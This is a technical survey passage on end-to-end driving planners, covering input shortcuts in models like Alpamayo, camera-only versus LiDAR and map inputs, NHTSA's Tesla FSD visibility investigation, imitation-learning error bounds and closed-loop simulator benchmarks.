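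Inputs also carry overlapping information. A model with several camera frames can estimate its own speed from how the scene moves, so removing the speed number may reduce its performance only a little, even if it relies on speed as much as before. Leaving out the number doesn't guarantee careful driving either. VaVAM plans from video and receives no ego state, but Cercola and colleagues found that in closed loop it collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo 1.5 and at the same rate.

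A large response to the ego state isn't a fault in itself. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead, so a speed error of only 10% moves the end of the path by 6.4 metres. Any competent planner would plan a very different path if it didn't know its speed. But on an empty straight road, blanking the cameras should change the path very little. The tenfold difference in Alpamayo 1.5 is therefore partly due to physics and may also reflect a shortcut, and the average over many clips can't separate the two.

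The effect of the navigation command is even harder to judge. Without a command, a model has to guess which way to go at a crossroads, so its error rises however well it perceives the road. Changing "go left" to "go right" would be more informative, because a model that uses both the command and the camera images should turn right where the road allows it and not where there is a wall. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Cercola and colleagues tested changing the command alone.

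A low error without images also does not show whether the planner can drive. In the Bench2Drive results that Tang and colleagues list, AD-MLP, which Zhai and colleagues had themselves described as an "impractical toy", completed none of the routes successfully.

### Adding an obstacle and changing nothing else

A more direct test is to change something in the scene that should change the plan, but recorded drives offer few chances to do this. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for moments when the car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful, because human drivers usually brake much earlier. They also found that, in 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the length of Alpamayo 1.5's plan correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). A good planner might have produced similar numbers,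 however, because most of these objects were cars parked at the curb and didn't require braking.

They therefore created pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator. The scenes in each pair have the same road, camera position and motion history, and differ only in whether an obstacle stands in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths would have taken the car into the space the obstacle occupied. At six new locations, the figure was 65.0%.

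A simple classifier could detect, almost without error, whether an obstacle was present from Alpamayo's internal image features, so the model had not missed the obstacles. In the scenes at 8 metres, most of the planned paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late. In another test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres.

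To check whether the model could produce a safe path, the researchers changed its flow matching but kept the network's weights the same. At each step, they added a push away from any path that went past a safe stopping point, calculated from the obstacle's true position. Collisions with the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining ones occurred at 8 metres, where some obstacles left too little room to stop. The network could thus plan to brake, but the image information did not influence it enough to make it do so.

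Obstacles in rendered scenes may look odd to a model trained on real video, which could explain part of the failure. In AlpaSim, where the scenes come from real recordings, Cercola and colleagues stopped a vehicle already driving ahead. In 24 cases where the ego vehicle had to brake, it slowed by about 2 m/s on average and still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of them. These events are also simulated, so they don't give a crash rate for real roads.

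Senna, a model that chooses a driving action in words, has the same weakness as Alpamayo. It decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not an obstacle was present, although it often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its prompt did change how often it braked. Such measurements can mislead. When Cercola and colleagues fed VaVAM the same frame repeatedly, it appeared to avoid the obstacle perfectly, but only because its paths had become too short to reach it.

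A model can also use its images and still rely on a shortcut. Fail2Drive, the set of paired CARLA routes from which Cercola and colleagues built their scenes, includes 30 objects that were absent from the tested models' training data. According to a September 2026 talk on KE:SAI's *Talks* page, several leading planners, including SimLingo, had memorised how to avoid familiar obstacles and ignored new ones. Blanking the images would not reveal this, because the models need them to avoid the familiar obstacles.

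### Training against the shortcuts

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a training method meant to prevent the speed and route-point shortcuts. Its 68-million-parameter model isn't a VLA model because it has no language model. It receives the front camera's current image and the one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, route points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead.

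The method holds back the tempting inputs until the network has learned to do without them. Training has three stages:

- In pretraining, the network learns to detect objects and map the road from images, with neither speed nor route points available.
- In midtraining, KE:SAI adds a planner that also receives the current speed. It learns to drive without route points.
- In posttraining, the planner receives the route points, while the image-processing part of the network stays fixed.

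Even in the last stage, the program drops each of the three route points with a probability of 91%. All three are therefore missing in about 75% of the examples (0.91³), where the planner has to rely on the images and its speed. Without route points, several paths may be right at a fork, so KE:SAI uses flow matching, which can choose one of them.

KE:SAI found that, with the same amount of computing, training first without route points and then with them worked better than supplying them from the start. This is stronger evidence for the method than a comparison with another team's model, because only the training order changes. The older camera image serves a similar purpose, because without it the planner would have to infer the scene's movement from its own speed. LightEMMA found little benefit from extra frames, but it tested them in open loop, where reacting late to a braking car adds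 only a few centimetres to the average error.

The same September talk describes LEAD, a project on driving in CARLA, in which supplying more closely spaced route points was one of the changes that sharply reduced infractions. When points are too far apart to follow a curve, they can lead the car to cut across it. Dropping most route points therefore doesn't mean that route information is harmful.

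In closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, KE:SAI's model outperformed Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. It has less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1's parameters and trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with Alpamayo 1's 80,000 hours. Training took under a day on one eight-GPU machine. The lead can't be attributed to the staged training alone, because the models differ in almost every respect and KE:SAI's data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, so the simulator's images may have been closer to what the model trained on.

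## Driving without LiDAR, radar and detailed maps

The experiments in the previous section removed inputs that camera-only models normally receive. Developers of these models had already left out LiDAR, radar and HD maps. The VLA approach doesn't require leaving them out, and Hu and colleagues list LiDAR points next to images among the possible inputs of a driving VLA model. The reasons involve training data and cost, and some are stronger than others.

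### The case for cameras alone

Most of the argument for driving without LiDAR and radar appears in the EMMA paper. Gemini and similar models learned from images and text, and typically can't take in LiDAR or radar data. Developers who want to add LiDAR need an encoder that turns laser points into tokens. Hwang and colleagues argue that such encoders generalise less well than image encoders, because much less LiDAR data exists and nobody has developed them on the same scale. This was a limit of the tools available in 2024 and doesn't show that driving without LiDAR is better. Hwang and colleagues list the missing sensors among EMMA's limitations and propose pretraining a large LiDAR encoder on data matched with camera images.

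Camera data is also plentiful. Waymo's internal planning dataset covers about 203,000 hours of driving, compared with 572 hours in its public motion dataset, and EMMA was still improving when it trained on the full internal dataset. Waymo's cars also carry LiDAR, so the abundance of camera data matters more to companies that collect video from ordinary cars.

HD maps cost money and go out of date. People made the road graphs (maps of lanes and how they connect) in Waymo's motion data by hand from complete recordings, whereas EMMA needs only directions like those from Google Maps. Roadworks can make a map wrong overnight. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a construction zone closes the left lanes, and EMMA identifies the blocked area and plans a path on the right. Software that relies on a wrong map can reproduce its errors. *Driver2Map* (2026) builds lane-level maps during the drive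 with the help of an ordinary road map and a satellite image. In one scene, a rival method drew a lane line in the wrong place, probably because of an error in the road map. But a car with a map also has cameras that can detect the cones, so outdated maps don't show that a car is better off without one, only that it shouldn't rely on the map alone.

The last premise, that training needs no manual labeling, is true, but it also holds for a planner that uses LiDAR and a map, as long as the recordings include them. So it supports learning from recorded drives, but not removing sensors.

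### What the car gives up

A camera-only model has to estimate distances from images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 60 metres away is 25 pixels high in the image. If the model misjudges that height by one pixel, its distance estimate is off by about 2.4 metres. At 30 metres, the same mistake causes an error of only 0.6 metres. The LiDAR on the nuScenes cars was accurate to about 2 centimetres. Distance errors also affect speed estimates. If one of two distance estimates made half a second apart is off by 2.4 metres, the estimate of the other car's speed is off by almost 5 m/s (17 km/h). Real networks reduce these errors by using many pixels and several frames, but the errors still grow with distance.

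Benchmarks for camera-based detection tolerate some error in distance when matching detections to real objects. On Waymo's public test, EMMA's precision in detecting vehicles was 16.3% higher than that of BEVFormer, an earlier camera-based detector, when both found the same share of the vehicles. Because the test tolerates distance errors, this result doesn't show that EMMA locates vehicles as accurately as LiDAR would.

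Cameras also depend on external light. LiDAR and radar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark, and low sun affects them much less. Fog scatters both visible light and LiDAR pulses, but radar waves pass through it well. An HD map also shows lanes that no sensor can detect because of a bend or worn paint.

Hwang and colleagues show three of EMMA's failures. In one, EMMA planned to move left and didn't detect a distant oncoming vehicle until the next frame. In another, it left too little room beside a motorbike, and the plan worked out because the motorbike later moved further to the right. In the third, it found the lanes directly ahead but not the point further on where two of them merge, possibly because the painted arrow had worn away. An HD map would normally show the merge, and radar with the 250-metre range of the nuScenes cars might have picked up the oncoming vehicle earlier,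 but Hwang and colleagues tested neither. They name EMMA's weak spatial reasoning without LiDAR or radar and its computing needs as obstacles to using it on the road. Even a streamlined version without written reasoning produces only three plans per second.

### EMMA against planners with LiDAR-based inputs

In October 2024, Hwang and colleagues compared EMMA with MotionLM and Wayformer, two models that predict how road users will move. They adapted both for planning by adding the navigation command. Instead of images, these planners received the past positions of other road users, a road graph and the state of the traffic lights. Waymo had derived these inputs largely from LiDAR data. The table shows the error in metres at three points in time.

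| Planner | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.696 |
| Wayformer | 0.046 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| EMMA | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.681 |
| EMMA, with internal data | 0.030 | 0.225 | 0.610 |
| EMMA, with internal data and reasoning | 0.027 | 0.203 | 0.543 |

When all three models were trained on the same data, EMMA's error at five seconds was 2% lower than MotionLM's and 8% higher than Wayformer's. At one second, it was about 30% lower than both. Wayformer's inputs probably helped at five seconds because the path depends more on lanes and other traffic over that time.

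Those inputs were better than a real car could have, because Waymo's software worked out the positions of other road users after the drive, using later frames as well as earlier ones. That makes EMMA's near-tie with the two planners more impressive. The 13.5% lead over Wayformer in the final row needs more caution, because that model was pre-trained on 50 times as many examples and also wrote out its reasoning. With the extra data but no reasoning, the lead was 3%. A version of EMMA built on PaLI-X, another pretrained Google model, still trailed Wayformer even with the extra data, with an error of 0.680 metres at five seconds.

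The experiment also doesn't compare cameras with LiDAR directly, because MotionLM and Wayformer received boxes and lines rather than laser points. A fallen ladder without a box would be missing from their inputs. The experiment shows that a camera-only model with enough data can imitate human paths as well as planners that work from boxes and lines, but it can't show how much EMMA would gain from its own LiDAR sensor.

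### Adding a sensor to the same planner

*LEAD* (2025) reports a more direct, closed-loop test. It trains TransFuser v6, a planner without a language model, on 73 hours of driving in CARLA and varies only the sensors. Each result is the average of three training runs. Longest6 v2 is a CARLA test with much longer routes than Bench2Drive.

| Sensors | Bench2Drive Driving Score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 Driving Score |
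|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras all around | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 2.0 | 43 ± 1 |
| + LiDAR | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 85.6% ± 0.0 | 52 ± 7 |
| + radar | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 85.3% ± 0.9 | 52 ± 1 |
| + LiDAR and radar | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 84.3% ± 2.1 | 54 ± 5 |

Adding either sensor raised the success rate by about six percentage points, or 13 more of the 220 routes. On the long routes, radar raised the Driving Score by about a fifth. Adding both sensors was hardly better than adding one, which suggests the planner mainly needed some direct measurement of distance and speed.

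Training made a larger difference than sensors did. The previous version, TransFuser v5, had LiDAR and scored 83.5 on Bench2Drive and 23 on Longest6 v2, far below the camera-only version 6. Version 6 learned from a demonstration program whose view of the scene is closer to what the planner can observe, and its architecture also changed. A weak camera-only planner therefore has more to gain from better training than from LiDAR, but a good one still benefits from adding LiDAR.

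All of this happened in a simulator with simulated sensors. On real recordings, *LEAD* drops LiDAR and radar because some of the benchmarks don't supply them, so the standard real-world tests can't show what the extra sensors contribute.

*AppleVLM* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a driving model built on a vision-language model. The model's Driving Score fell from 59.2 to 33.6 without LiDAR and to 29.8 without camera images. A model designed around two sensors can come to depend heavily on each, so the drop without LiDAR is weak evidence about a planner designed for cameras from the start.

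Comparisons between different models can favor cameras alone. Ling and colleagues report that BLUE, which uses a single front camera, outperformed rivals, including planners with LiDAR, in closed-loop tests on two benchmarks. But its 76.18% success rate on Bench2Drive is lower than that of TransFuser v6 with cameras alone, and TransFuser v6 improved further with LiDAR. A camera-only planner can therefore outperform LiDAR planners of another design and still lack information that LiDAR would provide.

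LiDAR can also help in training even if the car that the model later drives doesn't have it. *VLGA* trains a VLA model to predict a three-dimensional position for each pixel, using LiDAR measurements as the correct answers. The model scored 79.08 on Bench2Drive, only 0.71 more than the best earlier VLA model in its comparison and less than SimLingo, which scored 85.07 with one camera.

### Crashes in poor visibility

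Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the largest camera-only system on public roads. It is a driver assistance system, and the driver remains responsible. Tesla used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning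 software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), which cites Reuters. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

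The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Glare, fog and airborne dust are the main concern. In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed a way to read the camera sensor directly that eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA has asked which cars have this update and how far FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

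NHTSA doesn't identify FSD as a VLA model, so these crashes are evidence about camera-only driving in general. The evidence is serious but incomplete, because NHTSA has published neither a crash rate per mile in poor visibility nor a comparison with similar cars that have radar. The alleged defect is FSD's failure to recognise that its cameras were impaired and to warn the driver in time, rather than the choice of sensors itself. A camera-only car that reliably recognised the impairment and gave that warning could slow down or hand control to the driver.

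### Adding a map

*AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, argues that camera-only benchmarks are misleading for planners built to use other inputs as well. Its planner has 80 million parameters and no language model. Besides camera images and past motion, it receives a top-down HD map with 14 layers, such as lane boundaries, crosswalks and stop lines, and a second image of the planned route. A camera-only test removes information that the planner would have on the road, so the score can't reflect any benefit from the map. The group wants both camera-only tests and tests with the map, reported separately, because a map may also be missing in practice.

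Its own results don't show how much the map helps. They come from KITScenes, a German dataset that provides HD maps for its validation scenes but not for its test scenes. The average error over five seconds was 1.94 metres with map and route on the validation scenes, and 2.10 metres with cameras alone on the test scenes. The scenes are different, and the group warns against crediting the map with the 16-centimetre gap. It didn't run the planner on the same scenes with and without the map.

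The route is also a problem because it reveals where the human driver went, much like the nuScenes command. Software worked it out afterwards from the lanes the driver had used. The group also compared its planner with Qwen-Drive-1.0, a VLA model with about 4 billion parameters that used three front cameras. On 202 moments from the validation scenes, the two had nearly the same average error over three seconds (0.74 and 0.76 metres). Over five seconds, the VLA model had a lower error, at 1.69 metres against 1.88. The small planner had the map, the route and training on KITScenes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

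Training with a map also didn't keep the planner on the road. In a first trial in AlpaSim, a version trained with map and route drove five scenes without a collision but left the road in four of them, within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control. The group traced this to a shortcut in which the planner relied on its own recent turning, so a small turn led it to plan more and more turning.

Other tests of map input give mixed results:

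- The success rate of NovaDrive, the vision-language planner in *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025), fell by 7% without its HD map. It fell by 12% when the model trained on only a quarter of the data.
- *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that works from a list of objects instead of images. It did slightly better on Bench2Drive without an ordinary road map. Its developers suspect that CARLA has too little variety for the map to matter, and kept the map because they expect real traffic to require it.
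- *Driving on Memory* (2026) replaced the cameras of DrivoR with an HD map. Its PDMS on NAVSIM was 72.9 with the ego state alone, 86.6 with the ego state and the map, and 93.7 with the ego state and cameras.

The DrivoR result is the most surprising, because a map contains no cars or pedestrians, yet it gave about two thirds of the improvement that cameras did. A stored memory of each location, which can also reflect how busy a place usually is, raised the score to 91.1. Much of a good NAVSIM score therefore comes from knowing where the road goes, which camera-only planners have to work out from images. The experiment doesn't show what a map would add to a planner that already has cameras.

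### Grades that depend on maps

Planners that receive no map are often still scored using one. NAVSIM's checks need object labels and a map, and the curb collision rate on nuScenes needs the locations of the road's edges. This is reasonable for a safety test, since a pedestrian hidden behind a van is in danger whether or not a camera can see them.

Benchmarks that use maps and object labels for scoring cover only roads that somebody has mapped and labelled. This limits what their scores can show about driving on unmapped roads, which is part of the appeal of map-free driving. Planners that learn to predict NAVSIM's sub-scores, such as DrivoR, also depend on the map in training, because the correct sub-scores are calculated from it. DrivoR needs only cameras and its ego state when it drives, but a developer without maps and object labels couldn't train it in the same way.

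## Theory: why small planning errors can grow once the car drives itself

A planner that learns from recordings, with or without LiDAR and a map, gets its training examples from situations that human drivers got into. On the road, it has to handle situations that its own driving creates. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the two goals side by side. In simplified form, they are:

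Training: choose π to minimise the average of ‖a − π(s)‖², for states s from d_human

Driving: choose π to maximise the average of r(s, π(s)), for states s from d_π

π is the model, s is the state (the car's situation at one moment) and a is the path the human drove. The reward r is high for good driving, such as making progress without a collision. d_human is the mix of states in the recordings, and d_π is the mix that arises when the model drives.

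The states a model reaches when it drives (d_π) differ from those human drivers reach (d_human), so the model faces covariate shift. There is also an objective mismatch, because staying close to the human's path is not the same as driving well. An L2 score on nuScenes has both problems. NAVSIM's PDMS measures driving quality instead of closeness to the human's path, but the original test still starts every plan from a state that a human driver reached.

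### From one error to many

The standard result on covariate shift comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Think of a drive as T decisions, each either right or wrong, where a wrong one costs 1. On states from human drives, the model decides wrongly with probability ε. The argument then has three steps:

1. Until its first wrong decision, the model has done what the human would have done. The car is still in states like those in the recordings, so the chance of an error at the next step is ε.
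2. After a wrong decision, the car may be in a state with no training examples. In the worst case, every later decision is wrong too, so an error at step t costs T − t + 1.
3. Adding this up over all steps gives at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or ε·T(T + 1)/2.

The total can be larger if errors are more likely early in the drive. The general bound allows for this. The expected number of errors on human states is Tε, and none of them can cost more than T, so

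J(π) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a drive. The table gives the expected number of wrong decisions for ε = 0.001 and ten decisions per second.

| Length of drive | Decisions (T) | Errors don't affect later states (Tε) | Car never recovers from its first error | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 6 | 5,003 | 36,000 |

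In a one-minute drive, a model that always recovers immediately spends an average of 0.06 seconds making wrong decisions. One that never recovers spends about 15 seconds, a quarter of the drive. In the last row, the bound is larger than the number of decisions, so it is uninformative.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning the cost does grow with T² in some problems. They also tested the effect in a racing game, where a program learned from screen images to steer a kart on a track floating in space. When the program was trained only on a human's laps, the kart kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were all alike and contained few recoveries. According to Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, the kart fell three or four times per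 lap, although the program predicted the human's steering about as well on held-out recordings as on its training data. An open-loop test would therefore have missed the problem.

Errors can also feed back through the ego state. A model that has learned the shortcut of repeating its previous action keeps braking after it brakes by mistake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats this as another form of covariate shift.

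### DAgger and the linear bound

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The model drives, and a human expert gives the steering they would have chosen in each state it reaches. The program records the expert's steering without carrying it out, adds it to all earlier examples and retrains the model, which then drives again. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart in the racing game no longer fell off the track.

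For a model with an error rate of ε on the states that it reaches itself, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(human) + u·T·ε

Here u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof starts with the expert making all T decisions, then replaces the expert with the model one decision at a time. Each replacement adds at most uε, so all T add at most uTε. If an expert needs at most two seconds to undo any mistake, u is 20, and the bound for the one-minute drive is 12 wrong decisions instead of 360. If the expert cannot undo some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

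DAgger reaches this bound, plus a constant, after roughly uT rounds of training, if several conditions hold:

- An expert has to label the states the model reaches. Spencer and colleagues note that people find it hard to give good steering commands quickly without feeling their effect. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) adds that manual labelling limits how far developers can scale the method, though in a simulator a program can provide the labels.
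- Some model of the chosen type must have a low error on all the collected states together. ε in the bound is the error of the best such model.
- The learning algorithm must have "no regret": over many rounds, its average error has to approach that of the best single model. Bagnell notes that proofs of this exist only for simpler methods, such as linear predictors, although DAgger often works without them. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a VLA model with billions of parameters.

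### How well driving fits the worst case

The quadratic bound assumes that the car may never recover from a mistake, although frequent replanning lets a model correct some mistakes. Bagnell suggests reading T as how long one mistake still matters, which may be much shorter than the whole drive.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested how well current models recover from errors, using turns from three simulators that reconstruct real roads. In one simulator, they gave the car a small error 25 metres before a junction, for example half a metre to the side, 3 degrees in heading or 1 m/s in speed. The heading and speed errors had disappeared by ten metres before the junction, but between a fifth and a half of the sideways error remained at the entrance, depending on the model. Most models also steered back after drifting on straight roads.

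Inside junctions, the models recovered less well. Gao and colleagues took turns that three models had completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance. The models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Each model failed only when the car was rotated in one direction, which differed between models. Moving the car 5 centimetres to the side caused one failure in 176 runs. An uncorrected 4-degree error moves a car 70 centimetres sideways over 10 metres.

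They also tried the reverse on failed turns, rotating every plan by the car's current heading error relative to the human's path, typically less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued 3. The models' plans had thus lacked a small correction in the right direction.

The same study measured covariate shift directly. When a model called garage planned from positions on the human's path inside junctions, 2–3% of its plans were more than a metre off that path two seconds ahead. The share was 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

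Road geometry may explain why junctions are harder. A car 1.9 metres wide has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, and on a straight road the lane lines show where the centre is. A simple formula for the drift d shows how much this matters:

d_next = ρ·d + δ

Suppose the model adds a sideways error δ of 1 centimetre at each of its ten steps per second, always to the same side. If the model removes a tenth of the existing drift at each step (ρ = 0.9), the drift levels off at 10 centimetres. If it removes nothing (ρ = 1), the car is 6 metres off after a minute. If each step makes the existing drift 5% larger (ρ = 1.05), the car is 2 metres off after five seconds.

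Control engineers call the case with ρ below 1 stable. A stable car isn't enough, because the model's corrections can destabilise it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with T even when both the system and the expert are stable. Their proof covers models that output a single action for each state and change it smoothly between states, as a regression head does, but not flow matching, diffusion, or models that carry out several planned steps before using a new observation. They also proved that plain imitation avoids this exponential growth if the expert's examples are spread widely enough around the usual path.

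Their paper also explains why judging steering as simply right or wrong doesn't work well. No model matches a human's steering angle exactly, so by that standard every decision is wrong, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. For driving, one has to measure the size of the errors and whether they shrink or grow.

In theory, replanning as often as possible isn't always best. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that in stable systems, carrying out longer stretches of each plan can prevent errors from growing exponentially, because a flawed model has fewer chances to respond badly to its own errors. However, their experiments used simulated robots, and a car that follows a long stretch of an old plan may react too late to a pedestrian. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude from driving simulations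 that more frequent replanning doesn't necessarily close the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results; it helps only if the new plan leads back towards the lane.

Spencer and colleagues narrow down when quadratic growth can occur. When human drivers reach every state the model reaches at least 1/C times as often as the model does, the bound is the smaller of T·C·u·ε and T²ε. With C = 5 and u = 20, this is 60 wrong decisions in the one-minute example. Small drifts within a lane probably fit this case, because human drivers also drift a little. If the model reaches a state that no human driver reached, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains.

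*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from recordings doesn't have to lead to quadratic growth. It analyses the cross-entropy loss, which EMMA also uses, and bounds the error over a whole drive rather than at each step. For a given number of recorded drives, the model's performance gap to the expert grows only in proportion to T. The result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state and a model that could in principle copy that expert exactly. Human drivers don't meet the first condition. Simchowitz and colleagues also object that such proofs need a kind of accuracy that is unattainable when the outputs are continuous numbers.

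### Gaps that don't come from drift

A model could stay in familiar states and still drive badly because of the objective mismatch. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran the video-based planner VaVAM in the simulator HUGSIM. Its plans were closer to the human's path in runs that ended in a collision than in runs it completed, with median distances of 1.2 and 2.0 metres. This may be partly because a run without a crash lasts longer and gives the car more time to leave the human's path.

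Another gap arises when several futures are valid and squared error pulls the plan to the middle, as with the obstacle that half the drivers passed on each side. Suppose that in some state half of the human drivers stay in their lane and half move into the next one, 3.5 metres to the left. If the model plans a sideways position x, its average squared error is

½·x² + ½·(3.5 − x)²

The average squared error is lowest at x = 1.75, on the line between the lanes, where it is 3.1 m², compared with 6.1 m² in the middle of either lane. ADE uses the average distance, which is 1.75 metres for every x between the two lane centres, so it doesn't penalise driving on the line either. A model that samples a path can choose one lane, but it may choose the other when it samples again at the next planning step.

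Other road users also react. If a human driver merged in front of a van and the van slowed down, the recording shows only how the van responded to that merge. A model that merges a second later might meet a van that has sped up. Gao and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded paths in HUGSIM, which adds simulated cars to many scenes. The replays scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenes without added cars and 0.15 in scenes with them, because a replay can't respond to new traffic. HUGSIM steers some of these cars into the ego vehicle on purpose, so the drop is larger than ordinary traffic would cause.

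Finally, the controller may be unable to follow the plan. Suppose a plan has six waypoints half a second apart and one in the middle is 60 centimetres too far ahead. This adds at most 10 centimetres to the ADE. But if the plan is otherwise steady, the car would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² at that waypoint to follow it, which exceeds HUGSIM's limit of 4.05 m/s².

In 34 HUGSIM scenes, 44% of VaVAM's waypoints broke at least one such motion limit. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues added a short calculation that smooths each plan without changing its end point. It moved VaVAM's plans only 3 centimetres closer to the human's path on average, but VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. UniAD's plans moved 3 centimetres further away, and its score rose from 27.8 to 37.3. Planners whose plans were already smooth gained much less. The smoothing can't add a stop that the model didn't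 plan.

Results can also depend on the controller. When Gao and colleagues switched one simulator to a different type of controller, their model completed only half as many turns. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which gains from further training reversed after a change in the software that carries out the plans.

### Why a recording can't show the gap

Two models can produce identical plans in every recorded state but differ in states the recordings don't include. For example, when the car is half out of its lane, one model might steer back while the other continues straight. Every score based on those recordings will be the same for both models, however many recordings there are.

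A recording also leaves out the other causes of the gap. It contains only one of the valid futures, and the other drivers in it react to the human, not to the model's plan. Its next frame puts the car back on the human's path, however badly a controller would have followed the plan. NAVSIM and NAVSIM v2 detect some of these problems, but through simulation, not from the recording.

The theory doesn't predict how large the gap will be for a particular model, or even which of two models will drive better. Suppose model A makes a wrong decision in 0.1% of steps and each mistake affects the next 20 steps, while model B makes half as many mistakes but each affects 100 steps. Over one minute (600 steps), A has about 12 bad steps and B about 30. B would still score better in an open-loop test, which measures how often a model makes mistakes but not how long it takes to recover.

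## Tests in simulators that respond to the car

In a closed-loop test, the simulator must render new camera images from wherever the model's last plan took the car. The two common ways to do this are with game engines and with scenes reconstructed from recorded drives.

### Two ways to produce the images

CARLA builds its towns from 3D models, like a video game, so it can draw a scene from any position. Programs steer the other cars, which can brake or give way in response to the ego vehicle. Bench2Drive uses CARLA to test driving on 220 short routes, about 33 kilometres in total. According to Ling and colleagues, its 44 types of scenario cover 12 towns and 23 weather conditions and test five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

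AlpaSim and HUGSIM start from recordings of real streets. Software represents a recorded scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. It can then render views from nearby positions that the recording car never reached. NAVSIM v2 prepares a limited set of such views in advance, whereas AlpaSim and HUGSIM render each view when the simulated car reaches that position.

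| Test | Images | Other road users | One drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Computer-generated | React, within scripted events | About 150 m |
| AlpaSim | Reconstructed | Repeat their recorded movements | 20 seconds |
| HUGSIM | Reconstructed | Added cars in 81% of scenarios | Up to 100 seconds |
| Odyssey | Reconstructed | Repeat their recorded movements | Up to 100 seconds |

### The Driving Score

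The main result in Bench2Drive is the Driving Score. For n routes, it is

DS = (1/n) × Σ RC_i × p_i1 × p_i2 × …

RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completes. Each p is a penalty factor for one infraction on that route, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes a route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

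Papers also report the success rate, the share of routes that the car completes in time and without any infraction. The route in the example counts as a failure. SimLingo succeeded on 148 of the 220 routes, a success rate of 67.27%. Since its Driving Score was 85.07, it must have averaged about 54 on the other 72.

Success rate and Driving Score can rank models differently. *WZPlanner* (2026) tested four planners on driving through simulated roadworks. SimLingo had the highest success rate, but a planner that uses cameras and LiDAR had the highest Driving Score.

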